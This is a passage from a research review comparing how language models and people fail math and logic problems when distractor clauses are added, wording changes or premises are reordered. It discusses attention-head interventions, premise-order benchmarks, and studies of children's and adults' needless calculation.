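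The phrase "operation planning" suggests more direct evidence than the experiment provides. The experiment replaces the entire question, so it locates a range of layers without isolating a plan within them. Heimersheim and Nanda also explain that patching in this direction shows which states are sufficient to restore the right behavior, not which ones are necessary.

### Turning heads up and down

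Patching individual parts suggested that attention heads carry the damage. To find which ones, Qu and Gomes looked at each failed solution for the first sentence containing a number that appears only in the distractor. If a model writes "Five of the kiwis were small, so subtract 5", that sentence begins with "Five". They then calculated how strongly each head, through its attention to the NoOp clause, pushed the model toward or away from writing that first word:

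$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{p \in C} \alpha_h(p)\, w_h(p)$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens in the clause, $\alpha_h(p)$ is the attention from head $h$ to token $p$, and $w_h(p)$ is how much the information that $h$ copies from $p$ favors the first word. In layers 23 to 36, 134 heads opposed that word and 163 promoted it.

They doubled the output of these heads on NoOp problems that the model had failed. In a separate test, they switched the heads off on ordinary GSM-Symbolic problems that the model had solved. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after each change.

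| Heads changed | Failed NoOp problems, heads doubled | Solved ordinary problems, heads off |
|---|---|---|
| 134 opposing heads | 51 | 47 |
| 163 promoting heads | 33 | 6 |
| All 297 | 45 | 2 |
| Random heads from other layers | 19 | 98 |

Doubling the opposing heads rescued half of the failures, compared with 19% for random heads. Some failures are evidently so close to being right that almost any disturbance can fix them. If the doubling caused no new failures, accuracy on the NoOp problems would rise from 78% to about 89%, but Qu and Gomes report its effect only on failed problems, so the net gain is unknown.

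Doubling the promoting heads also helped, which the account does not easily explain. If these heads mainly drew the model into the distractor, doubling them should have made things worse. Qu and Gomes reply that the score covers only a head's direct effect on one word, while doubling changes everything the head does throughout the solution. That is reasonable, but it means that "opposing" and "promoting" poorly describe what these heads do overall. A simpler reading is that both groups help choose operations, and that strengthening either sometimes helps.

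The results with the heads switched off support this reading. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, labeled 60 failures from each condition. With all 297 planning heads off, 91% were planning failures, in which the model interpreted the problem correctly but used wrong operations or left some out, compared with 10% with random heads off. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles long, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. With random heads off, the model chose the right operations but answered 5,570. With the planning heads off, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied by 42, and answered 398.

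Removing the attention heads that promote the distractor is not a workable repair in Llama-3.3-70B, because it would also destroy the model's ability to solve ordinary problems. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies head removal to a related effect of irrelevant context, searching for a minimal set of heads whose removal stops it.

The random heads are an imperfect control because they all come from outside layers 23 to 36. Random heads from inside that range would show whether these particular heads matter or whether any large disturbance to those layers has the same effect. The 297 heads are also more than a quarter of all the heads in those layers, so Qu and Gomes are generous in calling them "compact".

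The rescue is much weaker in the two smaller models. In Gemma-2-9B, the better set of heads rescued 37% of failures, against 22% for random heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the figures were 26% and 21%, with margins of error of 8 or 9 points. Switching off the planning heads severely damaged performance in both models, but in Qwen switching off the opposing heads did the most damage, the reverse of the pattern in Llama. The evidence for planning heads is therefore stronger than the evidence that distracted models can be reliably rescued.

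### Does an orderly procedure rule out pattern matching?

The staged account is evidence against the simplest version of the pattern-matching hypothesis, in which a model goes more or less directly from familiar wording to a familiar answer. We would not expect such a model to represent an operation that researchers can move to another problem and apply to new numbers. A large drop in accuracy is also compatible with a mostly intact procedure, because a bad plan can make the answer wrong even if every other stage works.

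But Mirzadeh and colleagues' version of the hypothesis is harder to rule out, because it allows a model to match fairly abstract steps. A model might choose its operations by association, such as subtracting because of a remark about small fruit, and then fill in the numbers and calculate in the correct order. Qu and Gomes show roughly where the model makes this choice, but not whether it does so by inference or association. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) raises the problem that fragility tests usually can't separate a brittle core skill from trouble with surrounding skills, such as handling distractors. Qu and Gomes' work does help with this problem.

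Knowing where a distractor acts also doesn't show whether the clause was fair. Someone who reasonably decides that the small kiwis shouldn't count would plan different operations too, so some of the "corrupted" plans may be defensible.

All of this evidence about distractors comes from grade-school problems, and none of the three models is reasoning-trained. A model that writes a long chain of thought can return to the question and revise its plan, so the early layers' first choice may matter less. The closest evidence is from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details. The model attended much more to the distractor when it answered incorrectly. This is only a correlation, because the study didn't change the attention to see whether the answers improved. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge,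 a model can also attend to a distractor in order to dismiss it.

### Failures without a distractor

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked inside three smaller models for the causes of a different failure, the "flip", in which a model solves a problem in its original form but fails after a surface change. They changed the names in 341 GSM8K problems and the number format in another 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". For 60 flips per model, they copied internal states from the model's run on the original problem into its run on the altered one. They later tried to repair the failures by adjusting the models.

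| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Rescued by patching | Best repair rate | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% | localized |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% | distributed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% | entangled |

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localized because patching a particular layer usually fixed them. They think the disturbance passes through a narrow bottleneck in Llama but spreads along many routes in Mistral and Qwen. To distinguish Mistral from Qwen, they switched off either the attention heads or the MLP in one layer at a time. Switching off attention fixed more of Mistral's failures (27 of 60, against 21 for the MLP), while switching off the MLP fixed more of Qwen's (29, against 24 for attention).

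This doesn't necessarily contradict Qu and Gomes, who found the same four stages in models from three families, including a Llama and a Qwen. The two studies examine different failures. A NoOp clause can suggest a new operation, while "5 dollars" shouldn't change the plan at all, so there is no reason to expect them to cause errors in the same place.

The three failure types also rest on little evidence. Each describes just one model, and distributed and entangled failures are separated by differences of only five or six problems out of 60. The zero for Qwen is also odd, because copying the original states of the changed words at an early layer should nearly restore the original text, and early patches had nearly their full effect in Qu and Gomes's larger Qwen model. One possible explanation is that the copied states didn't line up with the right words, since changing "$5" to "5 dollars"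 can alter the number of tokens.

The flip rates are hard to believe. Mistral's 305 flips are 45.1% of all 677 problems, so its 63.1% rate for number formats means it solved at least 63.1% of the original problems. *GSM-Plus* reports only 39.6% on GSM8K for a model of the same name. Han and colleagues don't report how many problems went from wrong to right, so the net drop in accuracy is unknown.

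Their best repair for Llama was steering, which added the average difference between original and altered states back into the model. It fixed 27 of 222 failures (12%). They treat the higher repair rate for Llama as confirmation of their failure types, but they report no control with random adjustments of the same size. In Qu and Gomes's experiment, which used a different model and studied a different kind of failure, doubling random heads fixed 19%.

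## Reordering the premises of logic and math problems

Reordering a problem's sentences changes the order of its facts, rules and numbers but not their content. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested this change on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and PaLM 2-L, which all date from 2023 and are not reasoning-trained. In some settings, their accuracy fell by more than 30 points.

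### Building logic problems from if-then rules

Each logic problem lists rules such as "If kere and wope, then fum", then some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is riff". The question is whether another made-up word, such as "wozz", applies to her. The answer is always yes, but the model has to prove it, and Chen and colleagues accepted an answer only if every step of the proof was valid. The proofs use only modus ponens (if P, then Q; P; therefore Q).

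Here is a smaller problem of the same kind, with its four rules in three orders. In each version, the fact "Alice is dax" comes after the rules, and the question is whether Alice is tor.

| Line | Forward | Shuffled | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If dax, then fep | If wug, then zib | If zib, then tor |
| 2 | If fep, then wug | If dax, then fep | If wug, then zib |
| 3 | If wug, then zib | If zib, then tor | If fep, then wug |
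| 4 | If zib, then tor | If fep, then wug | If dax, then fep |

In the forward order, a solver who knows that Alice is dax can apply every rule in one pass down the list. In the shuffled order, the solver can't use line 1 at first because they don't yet know whether Alice is wug. Line 2 shows that she is fep, the solver can't use line 3 yet, and line 4 shows that she is wug. The solver must then go back to line 1 for zib and forward to line 3 for tor. With 12 rules, the solver has to do much more searching.

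The backward order is easier than it looks because the solver can start from the question. Alice is tor if she is zib (line 1), zib if she is wug (line 2), and so on down to dax, which is given. Logicians call this backward chaining.

Chen and colleagues measured how far an order departs from the forward one with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of rules that appear in the same order as in the proof, and $D$ is the number that appear in the opposite order. τ is 1 for the forward order and −1 for the backward order. In the shuffled example, three of the six pairs keep their order, so τ is 0.

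The researchers generated 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. Each problem came in five orders (τ = 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1) and with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules that the proof doesn't use mixed in, for a total of 27,000 problems.

### Accuracy by order

The table gives the percentage of valid proofs on problems with 12 rules and no distracting rules.

| Model | Forward | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Backward |
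|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every model did best with the forward order, and with 200 problems per cell, the margins were far too large to be due to chance. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved away from forward, ending 30.5 points lower. The two weakest models solved almost no problems in any order but forward.

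GPT-4-turbo generally did better with the backward order than with shuffled ones. The difference is barely visible in the table, but with five distracting rules added, GPT-4-turbo proved 72.5% of the problems in backward order and an average of 57.2% of the shuffled ones.

Premise order made almost no difference to GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on short problems. With four rules, it proved 99.0% of forward problems and 98.8% of shuffled ones. The gap grew to 5.5 percentage points with eight rules and 15.7 with twelve.

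Chen and colleagues conclude that distracting rules magnify the effect of premise order. In these results for GPT-4-turbo on 12-rule problems, they do so by some measures but not others. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Distracting rules | Forward (%) | Shuffled, average (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 80.8 | 15.7 | 16% | 5.5 |
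| 5 | 80.5 | 57.2 | 23.3 | 29% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 17.5 | 30% | 1.4 |

The relative drop supports the conclusion, but the accuracy drop rises and then falls, and the error ratio falls throughout, because distracting rules already cause many failures in the forward order. A safer conclusion is that a model has more trouble with distracting rules and a shuffled order together than with either alone.

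Models sometimes overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, so the position of the relevant rules is a possible confound. Chen and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-L by placing eight relevant rules before, among or after ten distracting ones. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 68% in the forward order and between 44.5% and 45.5% in shuffled orders, so position hardly mattered in these short prompts.

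### Inventing the missing fact

The researchers sorted the failed proofs into three types. In a wrong refutation, the model claims the conclusion can't be proved. In a rule hallucination, it uses a rule that isn't in the problem, and in a fact hallucination, it uses a fact that is neither given nor proved.

Fact hallucinations rose from 1.5% to 12.5% of GPT-4-turbo's answers when the order changed from forward to backward, and from 8.5% to 30.0% of PaLM 2-L's. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use rules in the order listed, so when the next rule doesn't apply yet, a model may make up the fact that rule needs. In the shuffled example above, it might start by stating that Alice is wug.

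This explanation fits GPT-3.5-turbo less well. Its most common error on shuffled problems was to claim wrongly that the conclusion could not be proved, which it did in 50% to 55% of its answers. GPT-4-turbo sometimes made this error too. In one problem with 22 rules, it proved that Alice is "wozz" with the rules in forward order, but after they were shuffled it reported no clear path to "fum", the last step before "wozz".

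### R-GSM: reordered math problems

For math, Chen and colleagues built R-GSM from 220 GSM8K test problems with at least five sentences. They kept the last sentence in place, rewrote the rest in a different order and checked that the answer was unchanged.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and loses 10 bills on the way home. He then spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He starts with 50 bills, gets home with 40 and has 20 after spending half. Those 20 bills are worth $400, which triples to $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills just before the question, although it still says that he lost them "while getting home". All four models solved the original and failed this version. In one published answer, the model subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end and gets 290.

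| Model | Originals (%) | Reordered (%) | Solved only the original | Solved only the reordered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 | 52 | 18 |

The last two columns show numbers of problems, calculated from the published percentages. Chance alone would not produce losses this lopsided. The losses were larger on long problems, at least for GPT-4-turbo, whose accuracy fell from 89.8% to 73.5% on the 49 problems that take six or more steps.

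To help rewrite the R-GSM problems, a program tried different sentence orders for each one until it found an order that made a language model fail. The researchers used that order if it left the answer unchanged. R-GSM therefore measures something closer to the effect of a bad order than an average one, and a random reordering would probably reduce accuracy less.

Chen and colleagues blame most of the errors on using numbers in the order in which they appear, but their own count supports this less clearly. Among the problems GPT-4-turbo solved only in the original order, 45% of the errors came from overlooking when events happened, as with Thomas, and 15% from reaching a quantity before the problem had given enough information to calculate it. The other 40% fit neither description, nor did more than half of the errors made by the other three models.

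### Matching the order to the solution

In *The Curse of Verbalization* (Findings of EACL, 2026), Zhou, Zou and colleagues asked whether a better order could make ordinary problems easier. They started with Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows set the direction the computer reads the program. GPT-4o predicted a program's output best when the program ran strictly from left to right.

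They then turned to math problems from GSM8K, from MATH (a set of competition problems) and from the 2023 and 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school contest. They chose problems that present their information in a different order from the published solution. Rewriting took two steps:

1. GPT-4o read the solution and listed the conditions and numbers from the problem in the order in which the solution used them.
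2. GPT-4o rewrote the problem to follow that list, or the list reversed, without seeing the solution again.

Zhou and colleagues ran each model on every version up to 15 times and scored whether at least one attempt was right (pass@k) and whether most attempts were right (major@k). They tested GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K and MATH, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME. In all four pairings of model and benchmark, the solution order scored higher than the original order on both measures. The results appear only as graphs, so the exact gains are hard to read.

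Reversing the order hurt performance less than using the solution order helped, and GPT-4o on AIME and GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH even did slightly better with the reversed version than with the original. The rewriting itself may have helped, since listing only the conditions that the solution uses may make a problem tidier. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two rewritten versions, which differ mainly in order, and it still favors the solution order. The AIME results deserve less weight because two years of the contest contain only 60 problems, even before the researchers made their selection.

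### Order and reasoning-trained models

Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, on MATH and AIME. R1 was more likely to find the answer at least once in several attempts when the premises were in the solution order, and less likely when they were in the reversed order. But order seems to matter little to whether R1's most common answer is correct, since the differences on major@k were marginal and followed no clear pattern on MATH.

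That conclusion applies to R1 with its answers limited to 256 or 512 tokens on MATH and 2,048 or 4,096 on AIME, though it normally writes much longer chains of thought. The researchers expected a good order to help most when the limit was tight, but it didn't, so a good order apparently doesn't reduce the amount of reasoning a problem requires.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jiang and Zhai (2026), tests much newer models. Its problems describe a line of people with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and ask which of two people is in front. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of four GPT models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, by at most 1.4 points. Rewording the sentences as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9 and 11 points, so these two models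 were much more sensitive to wording than to order.

This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because both versions were already shuffled and Jiang and Zhai never tested a forward order. The task also needs much less searching, because the question is always about the two ends of the line and a single sentence about either end is enough to answer it.

When Jiang and Zhai both reworded the problems and reshuffled their premises, GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered 77.1% of the originals and 82.6% of the altered versions correctly. With high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4% on problems about lines of 4 to 1,024 people. It wrote about 70% more reasoning for the altered versions, so a surface perturbation can make a reasoning-trained model do more work even when its accuracy barely changes. With 2,048 people, the scores were 94.0% and 65.0%, but those prompts also differed in other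 ways.

Together these results suggest that premise order affects reasoning-trained models much less than it affected the models of 2023. None of them is a direct test. A direct test would give a current reasoning-trained model Chen and colleagues' 12-rule problems in forward and shuffled order, with enough distracting rules that the model sometimes fails.

### Premise order and people

Chen and colleagues write that models are "much more susceptible to such ordering effects" than people. They did not test people themselves, but cite two older psychology studies to support the claim.

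According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning* (Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso, 1997) found that premise order had no significant effect on modus ponens but a significant effect on modus tollens, which infers "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q." For example, if a lamp is lit whenever a switch is on, and the lamp is not lit, then the switch is off. Many people miss this conclusion, but participants did better when they read the fact (here, that the lamp is not lit) before the rule. One plausible reason is that they then read the rule with that fact already in mind.

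The second study (Dekeyser et al., 2000) found that people prefer an order in which they can draw a conclusion as soon as they read each premise. This matches the models' preference for the forward order, but a preference doesn't show how many mistakes people make when the order is worse.

Neither study supports a comparison with the models. Girotto and colleagues varied whether a fact came before or after a rule, while Chen and colleagues kept the facts at the end and shuffled up to 22 rules. One-step modus ponens is also too easy for order to affect accuracy. According to *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, about 100% of people make that inference, compared with about 60% for modus tollens. GPT-4-turbo was just as insensitive to order on short problems, with about 99% accuracy on four rules in any order. People might well do badly on a shuffled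 list of 22 rules containing many made-up words, especially without taking notes.

The claim may be true, but the human evidence for it comes from much easier problems. A fair test would give people the 12-rule problems in both orders, with paper and plenty of time, and record how long they take, because a shuffled list might slow people down without causing more errors.

### When reversing the premises helps

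The forward order is best when a proof is a chain of rules. For other kinds of problems, reversing the premises can prevent a mistake. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, studied this using a psychological theory of why people fall for certain fallacies. According to the theory, people treat a premise that offers alternatives as a question and the next premise as its answer, and discard alternatives too quickly.

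For example, psychologists have given people the following problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60% of people say yes. But Sally could also have a king under the second alternative, in which Mary may have no ace.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models in the original and reversed order. In one problem in the original order, Google's Gemma-2-9B was given the premise that either reality warping is matter-moving or precognition is space-bending, and then the premise that reality warping either is or isn't matter-moving. The second premise is always true, so it adds no information, but the model concluded that reality warping is matter-moving. When it was given premises of the same two forms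 in reverse order, in a story about bioengineered organisms, it correctly drew no conclusion. The theory can explain this, because a premise that comes first can't look like the answer to a later one.

Reversing the order of the premises reduced the number of fallacies in all 38 models, and the reduction was statistically significant in 27 of them. GPT-4.5 committed 68% fewer fallacies, and the published figures are consistent with a fall from 25 to 8. For the reasoning-trained o1-mini, the figures are consistent with a fall from two fallacies to one. This 50% reduction was not significant, because a model that commits so few fallacies can't show much of an order effect.

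Richardson and colleagues say this mirrors human order effects. The comparison is loose because they didn't test people on their own problems and instead cite Girotto and colleagues for the human results. Reversing the premises helped people with modus tollens, but it helped models mostly with problems about alternatives.

A model's score can also rise after reordering just because its balance of "yes" and "no" answers shifts. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the arguments in a set of reasoning problems raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. GPT-4o answered "yes" less often after the shuffle, and "no" was the right answer more often than "yes".

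### Proposed causes

Chen and colleagues suggest two main causes for the order effect, left-to-right processing and training text, but test neither. Language models are designed to process text from left to right, so they can draw only on earlier tokens when processing each one. In the shuffled problem about Alice, the model processes "If wug, then zib" before any rule that leads to wug, so it can't connect the two at that point. It can still connect them later, because every token of the proof can draw on the whole problem.

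Left-to-right processing can't be the full explanation, since all four models Chen and colleagues tested work that way and the backward order affected them differently. The backward order was usually the second-best for GPT-4-turbo and generally the worst for PaLM 2-L.

The second proposed cause is training text, in which people usually state things in roughly the order in which they use them. Zhou and colleagues think that models learn from such text to discuss information in the order in which a problem presents it, a tendency they call the curse of verbalization. To measure it, they gave 12 models nonsense math problems full of invented terms from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and compared the order of the terms in the problem with their order in the answer. Their measure is the normalized edit distance:

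$$\text{flexibility} = \frac{\text{insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to match the two orders}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

Mixtral-8x7B scored lowest (0.425), and two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking (0.788) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.758), scored highest. Across the 12 models, higher scores correlated with better coding and math rankings on LMArena, a public leaderboard (−0.87 and −0.85, negative because the best rank is 1).

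The measure has a serious flaw in that repetition also raises the score. If a problem mentions terms *a*, *b* and *c* and the answer reverses them, the distance is 2/3. An answer that goes through *a*, *b*, *c* three times in the original order gets the same score, because six of its nine terms are extra. Reasoning-trained models write long answers that return to the same terms, so they could score high without reordering anything. Zhou and colleagues argue that dividing by length corrects for this, but it doesn't in this example.

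They also tested the training explanation in a better way, by trying to remove the tendency. They trained three open models on 1,000 problems whose premises appear in a different order from the one in which they are used. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 38.9% to 44.4%, Mixtral-8x7B fell from 29.6% to 20.4%, and Gemma-3 stayed at 59.3%. These scores are all consistent with a test of 54 problems, in which case Llama would have gained three problems and Mixtral lost five. The experiment is too small to support or undermine the explanation. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) takes a similar approach to logic problems, adding training examples in which premises and steps appear in different but equivalent orders.

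Asking the same three models to put the conditions in the right order before solving also gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the original order had already affected the models' internal states. The original problem remained in the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar had found that, for problems with distractors, a rewritten problem works better when it replaces the original.

*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) tested 16 small models on problems that listed mappings such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in 50 different orders and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The models that solved more problems also had internal states that distinguished the orders more clearly. The rank correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task, but the weakest was no longer significant after Tao accounted for model size. This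 is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can represent the order of the premises internally and still answer correctly.

Putting the shuffled problem in the prompt twice could help separate the two causes. Every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, which removes most of the disadvantage of reading from left to right. The rules stay in the same order, so a learned habit of following that order should still cause errors.

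## How people respond to irrelevant information and reworded problems

Education researchers added irrelevant numbers to children's word problems decades before anyone tried this on a language model. Their experiments, and later ones with adults, show that people also use numbers they should ignore and sometimes fail a problem after a small change. Very few researchers have given people and models the same altered problems, so it is much less clear how their errors compare.

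### Extra numbers in children's problems

Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, gave problems modeled on those in a national American test to 140 eighth-graders. They were less accurate when a problem required an extra step or contained irrelevant information. The review *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015) attributes errors caused by irrelevant information to students' belief that they should use every number in a problem.

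*The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021) tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six on matched problems. In one problem, 684 contestants start a cycling race, 248 drop out, and pupils must work out how many finish. The altered version adds that the contestants came from 10 countries. In a two-step problem, Linda works 4 days for 37 euros a day and buys a box of DVDs for 24 euros. The altered version adds that the box holds 3 DVDs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

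| Problems | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 21.6 | 37.8 | 65.1 | 75.6 | 48.8 |
| One step, irrelevant number | 18.5 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 73.1 | 45.0 |
| Two steps | 8.8 | 24.7 | 49.6 | 64.1 | 35.6 |
| Two steps, irrelevant number | 8.0 | 22.1 | 44.6 | 58.1 | 32.2 |

Pupils in Hickendorff's study did slightly worse on these particular problems when irrelevant numbers were included. Scores fell in every grade and on both types of problem, and the published standard deviations and correlations imply average drops of 3.8 ± 1.5 points on one-step problems and 3.4 ± 1.6 on two-step problems. Hickendorff concludes that the irrelevant numbers did not make the problems harder, because the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.42). But this apparently tests whether the drop would carry over to new problems, and each pupil solved only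 eight problems of each kind, which is too few to tell.

These distractors were also mild. The number of countries in a cycling race doesn't suggest any operation, so the sentence is more like Qu and Gomes's neutral control sentences than a NoOp clause. Those control sentences lowered models' scores by roughly as many points as the pupils lost. Hickendorff suggests the effect may also have been small because Dutch math lessons use many realistic situations, so the pupils may have had practice with untidy problems.

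The position of the irrelevant information can also matter. Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, found that position affected the performance of 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of math difficulties, even after accounting for skills such as arithmetic and nonverbal reasoning. Researchers can't use GSM-IC to test for a similar effect in models, because its distractor always comes just before the question.

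### Memory, habit and the rules of school

One explanation for these errors is limited working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. An extra number takes up some of this capacity and leaves less for the numbers that matter. If this explanation is right, children with better working memory should have a larger advantage on problems that contain irrelevant information.

Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016), in *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, measured the abilities of 701 second-graders in the fall and gave them word problems in the spring. Working memory, language ability, and earlier skill in arithmetic and word problems predicted success on problems both with and without irrelevant information. Only nonverbal reasoning, the ability to spot patterns and infer rules, predicted success on the problems with irrelevant information but not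 on the others.

This result suggests that the hard part is working out which information matters, rather than remembering it all. But an ability can significantly predict performance on one set of problems and not on another even when it predicts the two almost equally well. Hickendorff tested directly for such a difference in her older pupils and found none for working memory, nonverbal reasoning or reading comprehension.

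A second explanation is that people fail to suppress a habit. Houdé and Borst (2014), in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, describe a problem in which Bill has 20 marbles, five more than John, and children must work out how many John has. The answer is 15, but children often say 25 because they have learned to add when they see "more" and subtract when they see "less". This habit works on most school problems, but they have to suppress it to solve this one.

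Even people who answer correctly seem to have to hold it back. To show this, researchers use a method called negative priming:

1. The participant solves a problem in which the habit gives the wrong answer, such as the one about Bill.
2. The participant then solves a problem in which the habit gives the right answer.
3. The researchers compare performance on the second problem with performance after a neutral first problem.

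If participants suppressed the "more means add" habit in the first problem, they should find it harder to use in the second and be slower or less accurate. According to Houdé and Borst, experiments of this kind show that both children and adults have to suppress the habit. Counting only correct answers to the first problem would not reveal this effort. Similarly, correct answers alone would not reveal the extra reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote for Jiang and Zhai's altered problems.

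The third explanation is that school teaches children to produce a number whether or not the problem makes sense. The classic example is the "age of the captain" problem, in which a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and students have to say how old the captain is. In the original 1980 French study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers, for instance to get 36. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, note that children may know this answer is absurd. They don't believe that a math problem has to make sense, and they give the answer the teacher seems to want. Researchers call this the suspension of sense-making.

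A less absurd example is a problem in which Steve buys 4 planks, each 2.5 meters long, and wants to know how many 1-meter planks he can cut from them. Each plank yields only two whole pieces, so the answer is 8. A solver who uses every number and performs the obvious operation, 4 × 2.5, gets 10 without making an arithmetic mistake.

Strohmaier and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on 39 classic problems from this tradition and on ordinary ones. The reasoning-trained model o3 solved every ordinary problem in all five attempts. On the classic set, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80% for o3 and GPT-5. The models often refused to give the captain's age, but this problem is so famous that they may have learned the right response from discussions of it. Across nonsensical problems, including subtler ones, o3 calculated an answer from the given numbers without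 noting anything wrong 29% of the time.

Strohmaier and colleagues partly argue that models have learned the same bad habit as schoolchildren, and from similar material, because the most popular problem sets for testing and training models almost never reward a refusal to answer. But they did not test any students themselves, and the 78% comes from six- to eight-year-olds answering one problem.

### Adults who calculate for no reason

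Adults do something similar. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, asked about 100 people how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box 3 feet deep, 3 feet wide and 3 feet long. Only 26% gave the correct answer of zero, while 54% answered 27.

In their first main experiment, 1,794 adults each answered one question. There were three problems, each with an easier and a harder set of numbers:

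- Joey buys a pack of chips. Water costs $3.00, chips $1.00 and gum $2.00. How much did he spend in total? The harder prices are $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70.
- Billy has 4 pens and gives away 2 pencils. How many pens does he have left? The harder numbers are 28 and 9.
- A man packs 10 rolls of toilet paper into boxes of 5, with 2 boxes to a crate. How many boxes does he need? The harder numbers are 288, 12 and 6.

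The table gives the percentage of people who answered correctly and the percentage who gave the answer that comes from the unnecessary calculation.

| Problem | Correct, easier numbers | Correct, harder numbers | Needless calculation, easier numbers | Needless calculation, harder numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 73 | 58 | 23 | 37 |
| Pens | 90 | 72 | 10 | 27 |
| Boxes | 92 | 72 | 7 | 24 |

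The problem about pens closely resembles a NoOp problem. Giving away pencils doesn't change the number of pens, yet more than a quarter of the adults given the harder numbers subtracted 9 from 28. A model makes the same mistake when it subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis, but the adults' mistake is harder to defend because pencils are clearly not pens.

Changing the numbers also had a surprisingly large effect, lowering accuracy by 15 to 20 points even though the correct answers to the first two problems require no arithmetic. In GSM-Symbolic, where the new numbers did make the necessary arithmetic harder, most models lost only a few points. So a person who understands a problem won't necessarily do equally well with any numbers. The drops in adults' accuracy probably overstate the effect on ordinary problems, though, because Lawson and colleagues chose problems with a tempting wrong answer.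 When they tried nine other problems, seven showed the same pattern, but it was statistically significant in only three of them.

Lawson and colleagues suggest that people do more needless arithmetic when it is harder because a sum that is simple but not trivial draws attention away from the question. They also tested whether people infer something from the experimenter's choice of numbers. In a second experiment, 602 people chose the three prices in the chips problem themselves, from a menu of either round or less round prices. With round prices, 53% gave the needless total and 37% gave the correct price, compared with 68% and 17% with less round prices.

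This rules out the idea that people add the prices because the experimenter must have picked them for a reason, but not a broader version of the relevance argument that the GSM-NoOp replicators make. The experimenter still wrote the sentence listing the prices of water and gum, and asked how much Joey spends "in total", which is an odd way to ask about a single pack of chips. Some people who added the prices may have assumed he bought all three items.

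### A subtle distractor that failed to replicate

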